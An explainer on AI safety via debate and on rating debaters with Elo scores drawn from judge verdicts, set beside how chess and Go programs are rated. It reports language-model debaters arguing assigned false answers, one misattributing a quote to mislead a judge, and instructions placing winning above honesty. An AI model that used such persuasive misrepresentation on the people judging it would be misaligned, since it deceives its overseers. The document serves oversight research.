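# Measuring AI debater strength without ground-truth game outcomes

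## What does it mean for one AI debater to be stronger than another?

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model and usually knows or understands less than the debaters, picks the answer that seems right. This verdict decides who won. A debater that wins more verdicts than its rivals is stronger in roughly the sense that one chess program is stronger than another, and researchers have measured the difference with Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. The comparison is imperfect because a judge can pick the wrong answer, while fixed rules determine who wins a chess game.

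### The debate game and the comparison with Go

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. Other tasks, such as a backflip by a simulated robot, they cannot perform but can recognise when done well. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to see, so the paper proposes having a second AI system point out the flaw and the first reply.

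"AI Safety via Debate" describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads everything and names a winner, under an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. If the question is where to go on vacation, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to rule on the point where the argument stopped, not weigh all the merits of both places. The scheme relies on the paper's empirical claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

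One of the paper's examples shows how a weak judge could settle a claim it could not check alone. Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it again, and the halving continues until a single number remains, which the judge can test. In general, if Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can force a win when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, which means that she has some statement that the judge H will accept on question q whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". With enough turns, best play before a judge that runs in polynomial time can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial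 memory, which includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who makes no errors, and the paper presents it only as an analogy.

Irving and colleagues also took their main comparison from Go. A novice who sees the best move according to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go, chess and shogi, cannot tell whether the move is good. But the novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for a countermove, then ask for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the score can be counted. In this sense, they described "AlphaZero as our debate model with human judge replaced with rules of Go". The best move depends on a vast tree of possible continuations, but one game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree. They hoped that one line of argument between strong debaters would be evidence in the same way.

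Self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself, had already produced very strong players of Go, chess, shogi and Dota 2. It also keeps the two debaters evenly matched, which matters because if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways that Bob cannot refute. The authors knew of no theory, though, that explains why self-play should converge on optimal play. They described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

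The rules of Go settle who won, but a debate needs a judge, and people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins it, but acknowledges that few problems come in that form. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a formal version in which the judge is an algorithm. One player's expected payoff is the probability that the algorithm accepts, and the other's is the probability that it does not. Where a suitable debate protocol exists for a problem, the player arguing for the correct answer always has the larger expected payoff. Winning is therefore a sign of being right for such problems, but nobody has a similar proof for a person reading two arguments about a short story.

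### A debate about a short story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, staged debates of that sort between large language models, before judges who had not read the stories. In one story, two aliens discuss why they have come to Earth, and the question is what one of them, Paul, is doing in Tangier. Debater A had to argue for the correct answer, that Paul is on a business trip to find a source of protein. Debater B had to argue that he is scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists.

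In the story, the narrator asks Paul what brings him here, and Paul answers that he is doing research for a meat trust. Paul returns the question, and the narrator says that he scouts for thrill tourists. Neither reply has a "said Paul" or an "I said". Debater A opened by quoting the line about the meat trust. Debater B quoted the line about thrill tourists and attributed it to Paul. A correctly objected that the narrator speaks that line, but supported the objection only by repeating the meat-trust quotation. In the last round, B falsely claimed that Paul gives the thrill-tourist reply when the narrator questions him.

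Software had confirmed that B's quotation appears word for word in the story, but it could not confirm who was speaking. The human judge noticed that neither side had quoted a line naming the speaker, leaned towards B because the quotation was genuine, and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. Right after the exchange in the story, Paul frowns and complains that this sort of tourism could spoil a lot of good meat. A never quoted that sentence, though it would probably have won A the debate.

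A similar move failed in another transcript. B had to argue that a boy named Eddie taught his neighbour Teena about isotopes on a hike, and quoted Eddie's real explanation of them. A quoted the request from Teena's mother that had prompted the explanation, and pointed out that the conversation took place at dinner, after the hike. The judge chose A with 85% confidence.

### Winning, being right and being honest

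In the Tangier debate B won and the judge was wrong. Neither fact settles whether B is an honest debater.

A debater's persuasiveness is how often it wins. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters argue the questions twice, swapping their assigned answers, and averaged the results. Calculating this win rate requires only the judges' verdicts, and an Elo rating of debaters summarises it.

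Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label, the correct answer that the experimenters withhold from the judge. It can rise as debaters become less persuasive. The language models in these experiments had been through training that rewards honesty, and they often conceded when they had to defend a false answer. If a debater always concedes when it holds the false answer, the judge is always right, but the debater is a poor one, and the method would be worthless on a question where the debater itself does not know the answer. Khan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to tune debaters for their rating rather than for judge accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that high accuracy can also reflect what the judge knew beforehand. In one condition of that study, the model GPT-5.2 judged correctly 84.85% of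 the time before the debates and 90.40% of the time after them.

A debater is honest if it asserts what it takes to be true. In the 2018 game, debaters pick their own answers, so no one is forced to lie, and a debater that argues for an answer it knows to be false has chosen to do so. In the later experiments, the researchers assign the answers. B argued for thrill tourists because it was instructed to, and the same model would have argued for protein if the sides had been exchanged. For debates in which the judge could ask questions, the instructions even included the reminder that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". A debater's win rate with false answers therefore measures how well those answers can be argued before a given judge. B also misstated who was speaking. A researcher with access to the story could count such misstatements, but the win rate doesn't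 record them, so this would be a separate measurement.

Training can still connect win rates to honesty. Irving and colleagues reasoned that if the honest player beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. Their own first experiment also fixed one player as honest and the other as a liar. The debaters saw a handwritten digit, each claimed to know the digit, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images after a six-pixel debate.

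That argument is about what training would reward, and it is little evidence about the character of the debaters in the experiment. It also depends on the word "any". The digit game is small enough for a computer to search for the liar's best moves, and the liar still won on about one image in nine. Nobody can search the possible arguments about a story that thoroughly, so a false answer that loses today might win if a better debater defended it.

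### The standard test

Debate is meant for AI systems that outthink their supervisors. There were few such systems to experiment with in 2018, so the pixel game hid the image from the judge, giving the debaters an advantage in knowledge instead of reasoning. Most of the later experiments that bear on debater strength keep this information gap but use a text instead of an image.

The usual source is QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents, written by people who had read them. Khan and colleagues used its science-fiction stories, which have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Most date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so few judges would know them. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds had. They then cut the four answers to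 two, the correct one and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting. Few would dispute which answer is correct, and a judge who guesses is right half the time.

The debaters can read the story, but the judge cannot. They argue for three rounds, writing simultaneously, with at most 150 words per argument. Software checks whether each marked quotation appears word for word in the story, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and the judge is told to trust only quotations that pass. Without this check, a debater assigned the false answer could invent a story in which that answer is true. Both debaters get the same instructions apart from the assigned answer, because telling a model that its answer is false tends to make it concede, and different instructions could give the judge a hint. In real use, nobody would know which debater should get the instructions for defending a false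 answer.

Experiments of this kind usually include a baseline called consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer, which is correct in half the cases, and the judge can question it but hears from no opponent. A consultant arguing for a false answer can win by leaving out evidence. In one transcript, a consultant argued that a man unknown to the townspeople was using a false name, and never quoted the line in which the man mentions his home near the star Canopus.

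In these tests, "self-play" means a match between copies of the same debater, whereas in Go it is a way of training. Each copy wins half its matches on average whatever its skill, so self-play cannot rank debaters, but it does show how often the judge finds the correct answer when both sides are equally able. Researchers compute ratings from the results of cross-play, in which different debaters face each other.

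Khan and colleagues used best-of-N to get debaters of many strengths without retraining any. The debater writes N candidate arguments, and a scoring model without access to the story estimates how likely each is to persuade the judge against a dummy opponent who just insists on being right. The debater then uses the candidate with the highest score. An argument's truth affects this selection only to the extent that it raises its score.

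### Questions without labels

All these experiments use questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the aim as a reliable training signal when human supervision is scarce, limited, or less capable than the system under supervision. A researcher in that position can still collect verdicts and compute win rates and ratings, which Khan and colleagues chose because they need no labels. But the researcher can't measure judge accuracy or compare how a debater does with true answers and with false ones. Without the story and the label, the Tangier debate would be recorded as a win for B, and only the judge's lower confidence would distinguish it from A's win in the debate about Teena.

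## How do game programs measure their progress?

Developers of chess and Go programs measure progress by playing a new version against known opponents and converting the results into Elo ratings. Researchers later adopted the same rating system for AI debaters.

### From results to ratings

The Elo system gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. If player A's rating is d points above player B's, A's expected score is

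E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. In a game without draws, E is A's probability of winning. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%.

The Elo formula follows from assuming that each player has a positive strength s, and that A beats B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B). A player of strength 3 then beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. The odds in A's favour are s_A/s_B, and these odds multiply along a chain. If A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 9-to-1 favourite over C. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. If each player's rating is 400 log₁₀ s, and A's rating is d points higher than B's, then s_A/s_B equals 10^(d/400), and dividing the top and bottom of the probability by s_A gives the Elo formula.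 The 400 is a convention that makes a 400-point lead mean odds of 10 to 1.

Statisticians call this assumption the Bradley–Terry model. To rate many players at once, a computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. At those ratings, each player's total expected score equals its actual total. Suppose A beats B in 75 games out of 100, B beats C in 75 out of 100, and A beats C in 80 out of 100. Under this model, the first two results imply that A should beat C 90 times, so no set of ratings can reproduce all three. The best fit puts A 149 points above B and B 149 points above C. It predicts 70, 70 and 85 wins, which gives A 155 wins in total, the same number it actually won.

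Chess federations use a shortcut to update ratings after each game. A player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K sets the size of the step. With K at 20, a player rated 200 points above their opponent gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would not change them. A rating of 2,900 therefore means nothing until somebody fixes the rating of at least one player. There is also no finite best rating for a player that has won all its games, because a higher rating always fits the results better. BayesElo, the software used to compute the AlphaGo ratings, keeps ratings finite by assuming in advance that very large differences are unlikely.

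### Rating AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a tournament held to rate it, between versions of AlphaGo and five other programs. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against the other programs. Such a high score shows little about how much stronger AlphaGo was, so the researchers also gave some opponents a four-stone head start. AlphaGo still won 77% of those games against Crazy Stone, the highest-rated of the other programs.

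They fixed the scale with Fan Hui, the European champion, whose rating was 2,908. That put AlphaGo at 2,890 on one machine and 3,140 on many, with Crazy Stone at 1,929 and GnuGo, the weakest program, at 431. The paper equates a 230-point gap with a 79% chance of winning, which agrees with the formula above. (The version printed in the paper has a natural exponential in place of the power of 10, and would give 64%.)

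AlphaGo Zero, the next program, learned Go entirely from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports a rating of 5,185 for it, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) tracks its rating during training.

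| Program | Opponents in the rating games | Time per move | What fixed the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Its own variants, Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego, GnuGo | Up to 5 seconds | Fan Hui at 2,908 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after training | Three earlier AlphaGos, its own network without search, older Go programs | 5 seconds | Earlier ratings of four programs, plus AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol |
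| AlphaZero, during training | Its own successive versions and one established program per game | 1 second | Public ratings of the established programs |

A rating applies to a program running on particular hardware with a particular amount of thinking time. With two seconds per move, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,181 on one graphics processor and 2,890 on eight. AlphaGo Zero's neural network, choosing moves without lookahead, had a rating of 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program. Within these limits, ratings can predict results well. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master implies that it should win 87% of their games. In a separate match, with two hours per player instead of five seconds per move, it won 89 games out of 100.

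Rating points don't mean the same thing in every game, however. AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading chess program, at one minute per move. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) pointed out that this score of 64% is a lead of only about 100 points. It also noted that AlphaGo Zero's rating was over 1,500 points above those of the best human Go players, while AlphaZero's chess rating was less than 700 points above those of the best human chess players. Chess games between strong players usually end in draws, which bring scores closer to 50% and make the rating gaps smaller.

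*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a longer match, with three hours per game, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero won 96% of the games that produced a winner, but the Elo formula gives it a lead of only about 52 points because each draw counts as half a win.

### Testing a single change

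Developers also need to know whether the latest change helped. During AlphaGo Zero's training, each new version of the network played 400 games against the current best version and replaced it if the new version won more than 55% of them. A 55% score corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. An equally strong version would pass by luck about one time in fifty.

Stockfish is so strong that its developers look for gains of one or two Elo points. A two-point lead means an expected score of 50.3%, and it takes tens of thousands of games to distinguish that from 50%. The Stockfish project runs these games through a system called Fishtest, which can use tens of thousands of processor cores. The two versions being compared play pairs of games with colours reversed, so that neither benefits from a favourable opening. Khan and colleagues made debaters swap answers for the same reason.

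Fishtest decides when to stop with a sequential probability ratio test. The developer chooses two possible values for the change's effect, such as gains of 0 and 2 points. As results come in, the software divides their probability under the second value by their probability under the first, and takes the logarithm of that ratio. The change passes if the logarithm reaches 2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94. The limit of 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, or 0.95/0.05, and keeps the risk of a wrong decision to about 5% in each direction. Large gains are detected sooner. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine developers, gives an example in which a change with an estimated gain of 14 points passed after 4,186 games.

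One Stockfish change from May 2026 shows how narrow such a result can be. Next Chess Move, which tracks the program's development versions, reports in *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) that the change adjusted numerical settings for very long games. It passed one test after 78,172 games, with 20,207 wins and 19,894 losses, and a second after 44,360 games. The wins and losses in the two tests work out to gains of about 1.4 and 2.4 points. In short games, the effect was estimated at −1.5 points, give or take 1.5. The change probably made Stockfish slightly stronger in very long games and slightly weaker in short ones.

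Some changes to a game program are made for reasons other than strength, and these only need to avoid weakening it. In August 2026 a developer improved Stockfish's search for forced checkmates, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) lists two tests to rule out a loss of strength. In the second test, the new version lost 16 more games than it won out of 253,488. It still passed, because a real loss of 1.75 rating points would have produced a much worse result.

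Hundreds of small gains, each measured against the previous version, may not add up to the expected gain over an older version. Next Chess Move checks this by having each development version play 20,000 games against a fixed opponent, Stockfish 14 (*Dev Builds » 20260819-1642*, 2026).

### What a rating can miss

A player's rating depends on who else is in the pool. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example with three players: A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, the fitted ratings predict that A will beat B in 67% of their games. Adding nine near-copies of C widens the gap between A's and B's ratings, because A beats the copies far more often than B does. The prediction then rises to 85%, even though A still wins only 55% of its games against B.

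In another example from the same paper, one player beats each of its two rivals more than half the time but has the same rating as a rival that beats only one opponent. When all players play the same number of games, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks them by total score, so a large margin over one opponent can make up for losing to another.

The model also assumes that players can be ranked by strength, which fails in rock-paper-scissors. If three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively, each wins half its games in a round robin. Elo therefore rates them equally and gives each player a 50% chance in every match, although the result of every match is certain. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) concludes that Elo "has no predictive power" in cyclic games.

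According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), most real games combine a part in which players can be ranked with a cyclic part, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Researchers have proposed ratings with several numbers per player to capture the cyclic part as well.

AlphaGo's own tournament may contain a cycle. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) looked at two stripped-down versions of AlphaGo, one that relied on its value network, which estimates who is winning, and one that relied on its policy network, which proposes moves. The value version beat the policy version, the policy version beat the commercial program Zen, and Zen beat the value version. The evidence for the last result is weak, because the value version won 40% of its games against Zen, with a 95% confidence interval that Silver and colleagues gave as 12% to 77%.

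The policy version won every game it played against Zen, yet its rating was 371 points below Zen's, a gap that predicts about one win in ten games. The two seem to have played only a few games, and the policy version lost 92% of a larger number of games against Crazy Stone, a program rated close to Zen. The larger set of results had more influence on the fitted rating.

Cycles seem to be less of a problem among the strongest players. *JiangJun* (2023) examined over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform and found the strongest cycles among players with middling ratings. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes cycles in video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2, but also that many players can still be put in a consistent order. The choice of players also affects whether cycles appear. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found strong cycles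 among a wide range of strategies for Go on a 3×3 board, but not among the AlphaGo versions on the full board. The boards are too different for a close comparison, but a set of programs from one line of development may not include the players that would reveal a cycle.

Ratings based on self-play can overstate a program's progress. *Impartial Games* (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. It gave each new version a starting rating of 1,000 and updated it from games within the program's own family. The ratings generally rose during training, but they measured strength only relative to that family. If each of ten successive versions beats its predecessor 64% of the time, the ratings rise by 1,000 points, which implies that the last version would beat the original in 99.7% of games. But a version can beat its predecessor by exploiting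 a habit that no other opponent has, so the summed gains can overstate the improvement. Silver and colleagues, who developed AlphaGo Zero, included games against people in their calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

A program can earn a high rating against every available opponent and still have a serious weakness. Superhuman Go programs, for example, have lost to opponents that researchers trained specifically to beat them.

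### Distance from perfect play

Poker researchers have a measure that doesn't depend on a pool of opponents. A strategy's exploitability is the average amount it would lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. This opponent knows the strategy completely, including how often it bluffs, but not which cards it holds. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, let b₁ be the most that such an opponent can win on average from the first seat, and b₂ the most it can win from the second. Then

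exploitability = (b₁ + b₂) / 2.

Averaging over the seats cancels any advantage of position. Perfect play in this sense, called a Nash equilibrium, has an exploitability of zero. In poker, exploitability is usually measured in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

Suppose, for example, that the loser of a rock-paper-scissors game pays the winner one coin. Someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of one coin per game, because paper beats them every time. If they play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best reply is still paper, which wins half the games and loses a quarter, so their exploitability drops to a quarter of a coin. Playing all three equally often brings it to zero.

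Exploitability and Elo can rank the same players in opposite orders. In a rock-paper-scissors pool full of people who always play rock, someone who always plays paper gets the top rating, even though they would lose every game to someone who always played scissors. A player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but they score only 50% on average and are rated between the paper player and the rock players.

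The best possible opponent for a program can be hard to find. For small poker games, a computer can calculate that opponent's strategy exactly. For the largest ones it cannot, so researchers train an opponent against the program and measure how much the opponent wins. The result is a minimum, since a better opponent might win more. Finding a weakness is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one.

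### Checking a proxy against match results

Final results arrive late, so a developer may want an earlier signal. The Chinese card game GuanDan is a good test case for such a signal. Two teams of two play a series of rounds, and each team has a level that starts at two and rises towards ace. *Mastering the Game of Guandan with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Regulating* (2024) explains that winning a round moves a team up by as many as three levels, depending on where its two members finish. To win the match, a team at ace must win a round without either member finishing last. Gaining one level can matter much more late in a close match than at the beginning.

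In *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that estimates each team's chance of winning the match from public information between rounds, such as the two teams' levels. They used 2,000 complete matches, holding out 390 for testing. They then used the change in a team's estimated chance over a round as a measure of its progress.

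In a first check, a model that let the value of a level depend on the state of the match predicted the winners of held-out matches slightly better than one that gave every level the same value. Log loss, a penalty for confident wrong predictions, fell from 0.5446 to 0.5398. This improvement was statistically clear, but two other measures of prediction quality showed no reliable gain.

The researchers then added the progress measure to the training signal of a self-play program. A baseline program learned only from the levels gained in each round and the final result. Both programs started from the same network and trained on the same number of matches. The researchers compared programs by playing each test match twice, with the teams swapped. One program trained with the progress measure won 57.2% of 2,000 matches against its baseline, a lead of about 50 Elo points, which looked like a clear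 success.

But that program was selected from several training runs. Because training involves chance, Zou and colleagues repeated the comparison with five new random starting points, and the progress measure didn't help in any of them. The average effect was −0.056 on a scale from −1 (losing every match) to +1 (winning every match), with a 95% interval from −0.083 to −0.030. Across all ten runs, the average was −0.030 and the interval included zero. They checked whether the predictor's accuracy, the choice of versions to test or the length of training explained the pattern, and none did.

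The researchers had to train again to discover that the training method was unreliable. More test matches would only have given a more precise rating for the one successful program. The signal passed a test of prediction but then failed a test of usefulness as a training target. The researchers could run the second test only because the rules of GuanDan determine the winner independently of the signal. The experiment covers one card game and one learning method, so it doesn't show that predictive signals generally fail as training targets.

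### What the rules supply

The rules of a game determine who won, and winning is the skill the developers want. A Go program that wins because its opponent misjudges a certain kind of position has still played better Go in that game. The problems with Elo concern which opponents a program faced, how many games it played, and whether its results will carry over to other opponents, not whether its recorded wins were real.

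The rules of Go and chess determine the result of every position under perfect play, but finding that result could mean searching an impossible number of continuations. Silver and colleagues put Go at about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, which gives roughly 10^360 sequences. AlphaGo's value network only estimates the result, and it learned to do so from the outcomes of games between copies of an imperfect player.

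A few games are simple enough to solve. In Nim, where whoever takes the last object wins, a player can write the size of each heap in binary and line up the digits. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win. For example, heaps of one, two and three objects become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move should lose. In solved games like Nim and Counting-to-21, a researcher can check a finished game to see whether the winner had been in a losing position and won only because the opponent made a mistake.

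The label is the closest thing a debate has to this knowledge of who should have won. Like a game, a debate has a definite winner, but winning isn't the skill that researchers want. A player who wins at Nim from a lost position has still succeeded at the game, but when debater B won the debate about Tangier, the judge was left with a false belief.

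## How is a debater rated from a judge's verdicts?

Khan and colleagues rated debaters with the Elo formula used in chess, with a judge's verdicts in place of game results. They calculated how often one debater beat another over a large set of questions, then searched for the ratings that best matched these win rates.

### From verdicts to a rating difference

A match in this procedure consists of many debates. Two debaters, D₁ and D₂, argue over N questions, each with two possible answers, a₁ and a₂. D₁ defends a₁ every time and D₂ defends a₂. D₁'s win rate is

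ω₁ = (number of questions on which the judge picks a₁) / N.

The debaters then swap answers and argue all the questions again, because some answers are easier to defend than others. The average of D₁'s two win rates, ω̄₁, determines the difference between the two ratings, E₁ and E₂:

ω̄₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), or E₁ − E₂ = 400 log₁₀(ω̄₁ / (1 − ω̄₁)).

Suppose debater X beats debater Y 70% of the time when X defends answer a, and 50% of the time when X defends answer b. X's average win rate is 60%, which gives X a lead of about 70 points. A researcher who didn't swap the answers would have reported a lead of 147 points if X always defended answer a, and no lead if X always defended answer b. The same results show how much easier answer a is to defend. It wins 70% of the time when X defends it and 50% when Y does, which also averages 60%, so in this example defending answer a gives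 the same advantage as X's greater skill.

Swapping the debaters' answers balances the assignments exactly. Assigning answers at random would also remove the bias on average, but in a small sample one debater could still get the easier answer more often.

Language model judges may also favour an answer because of where it appears in the transcript. Khan and colleagues therefore had the judge read each transcript twice, with the debaters' positions reversed the second time. Reversing the positions needs no new arguments, whereas swapping the assigned answers requires a new debate.

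Averaging over questions can make a difference in skill look smaller. Suppose that on half the questions, one answer is so easy to defend that it wins whoever argues for it. Two debaters who swap sides on these questions each win once and lose once. If X wins 70% of the debates on the remaining questions, it wins 60% overall, which gives it a rating lead of 70 points. On the remaining questions alone, its lead would be 147 points. Draws shrink rating gaps in chess in much the same way. The rating gap between debaters therefore depends partly on how many of the questions are open to argument.

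### Choosing the matches

Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters built from four language models. They varied the debaters' strength with best-of-N and with a method in which another model criticises a draft argument and the debater rewrites it. Each match used 291 questions argued from both sides, making 582 debates. Playing all 190 pairings would have taken more than 110,000 debates.

The researchers used a Swiss-style tournament. They first ranked the debaters by expected strength, based on smaller trials. Each debater played its nearest neighbour on the list, and the winner got one point. After each round, the researchers sorted the list by points and paired each debater with the nearest one it had not yet met. The usual number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of players, rounded up, which is five for their 20 debaters. They stopped after four rounds, or 40 matches, because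 the ratings already seemed representative and a fifth round would have cost more than they thought it was worth.

For example, one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, using best-of-8, won its first two matches, both against other versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 56% and 62% of the verdicts. These wins moved it up the list, so in the third round it was paired with GPT-4-Turbo using best-of-32, the debater that finished first under the same judge. It won only 18% of those debates, and in the fourth round it lost to Claude 1.3 with 38%.

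The points serve only to choose opponents. Every win earns one point regardless of the margin, but the ratings come from the win rates, so they reflect it.

### Fitting the ratings

A computer then looks for the 20 ratings that come closest to reproducing the 40 averaged win rates. Khan and colleagues measured closeness by squared error, which means that the computer minimises

Σ (predicted win rate − actual win rate)²

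over all the matches. This differs from the Bradley–Terry fit described in the previous section. In the three-player example there, the Bradley–Terry fit put 149 points between neighbours and predicted win rates of 70%, 70% and 85%. Minimising squared error puts 159 points between them, and predicts 71%, 71% and 86%. The choice of method matters little when the results are consistent with one another, and more when they are not.

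To anchor the scale, the researchers fixed one debater, Claude 2.1 without best-of-N, at zero. They rated GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 at 141, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 at 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 at −60. The two GPT debaters never met in the tournament, but the 201-point gap between their ratings predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 76% of their debates.

As a check, Khan and colleagues also computed ratings with TrueSkill, a system that estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of about 0.99 and ranked the debaters in the same order. Because both methods used the same verdicts, this agreement shows that the choice of rating system made little difference, but it doesn't show that the verdicts measured skill well.

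### Other ways to run the tournament

Two other studies adapted this approach to rate debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debaters on several kinds of question. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) rated checkpoints of a single model, which are copies saved at different stages as it learned to debate.

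| | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Arnesen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 20 versions of four models | Five, including two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5 | Checkpoints of one small model |
| Pairings | Swiss-style, 40 of 190 | 512 sampled debates | Every checkpoint against every other |
| Length of debate | Three rounds | Opening arguments only | Two rounds |
| What counts as a win | The verdict in one debate | The verdict in one debate | Higher average confidence after arguing both sides |
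| Reported result | Elo points | Elo points on a different scale | Chance of beating an average debater |

Rating points from the first two studies can't be compared directly, because Kenton and colleagues divided rating differences by 500 instead of the usual 400. A 60% win rate gives a lead of 88 points on their scale and 70 on the usual one. Their debaters also never replied to each other, so the ratings measure skill at opening arguments, not rebuttal.

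If the 512 debates were spread evenly over the ten possible pairs, each pair met about 51 times. A 50% win rate over 51 debates has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues fitted their ratings by likelihood instead of squared error because they found it worked better with few games.

Arnesen and colleagues used the judge's confidence as well as its choice. Suppose the judge gives debater X a 70% chance of being right when X defends answer a, and a 40% chance when X defends answer b. Khan and colleagues would count one win and one loss. Arnesen and colleagues would average the two figures to 55% and award the question to X. If every question went this way, Khan and colleagues' method would rate X and its opponent Y as equals, while Arnesen and colleagues' method would have X winning every time. Counting confidence picks up small but consistent advantages that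 verdicts alone miss, provided the judge's confidence is reliable. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human judgments of debates partly to improve this reliability.

They then converted each checkpoint's rating into its chance of beating an average debater from the same pool. This was 31% for the model before self-play training and 67% at the end of training. These figures imply a gap of about 262 rating points, which corresponds to an 82% win rate for the final model against the starting one. The final model won 82.5% of their direct match. The ratings were computed partly from that match, so the agreement shows that they fit an important result closely, but it isn't an independent test. The percentages also depend on the pool, because adding more weak checkpoints would raise every other checkpoint's chance of beating the average without making any of them a better debater.

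Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar round robin in 2023. They combined training checkpoints with different levels of best-of-N and had them all debate one another to see whether the gains from the two methods added up. They did, as ratings rose with training and rose further with best-of-N.

### Why the rating needs no labels

Khan and colleagues call the win rate and the rating unsupervised, meaning that a researcher can calculate them without knowing the correct answers. They did use labels to organise their own matches, in which each debater defended all the correct answers in one half and all the incorrect ones in the other. But because each debater argues both sides of every question, the average win rate would be the same if a coin toss had decided which answer to call a₁. A researcher needs labels only to score the two halves separately, as Khan and colleagues did to compute separate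 ratings for correct and incorrect answers.

Developers can therefore use the rating to guide changes to a debater, as Stockfish's developers use match results. Khan and colleagues tested changes to the debaters' instructions by running small tournaments between four versions. Letting a debater plan in private before writing its argument raised the ratings of both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Telling it how the judge would score the debate helped Claude 2.1 slightly but did not help GPT-4-Turbo. Adding examples of past debates to the instructions helped Claude 2.1 little, and it did worse with 32 examples than with none.

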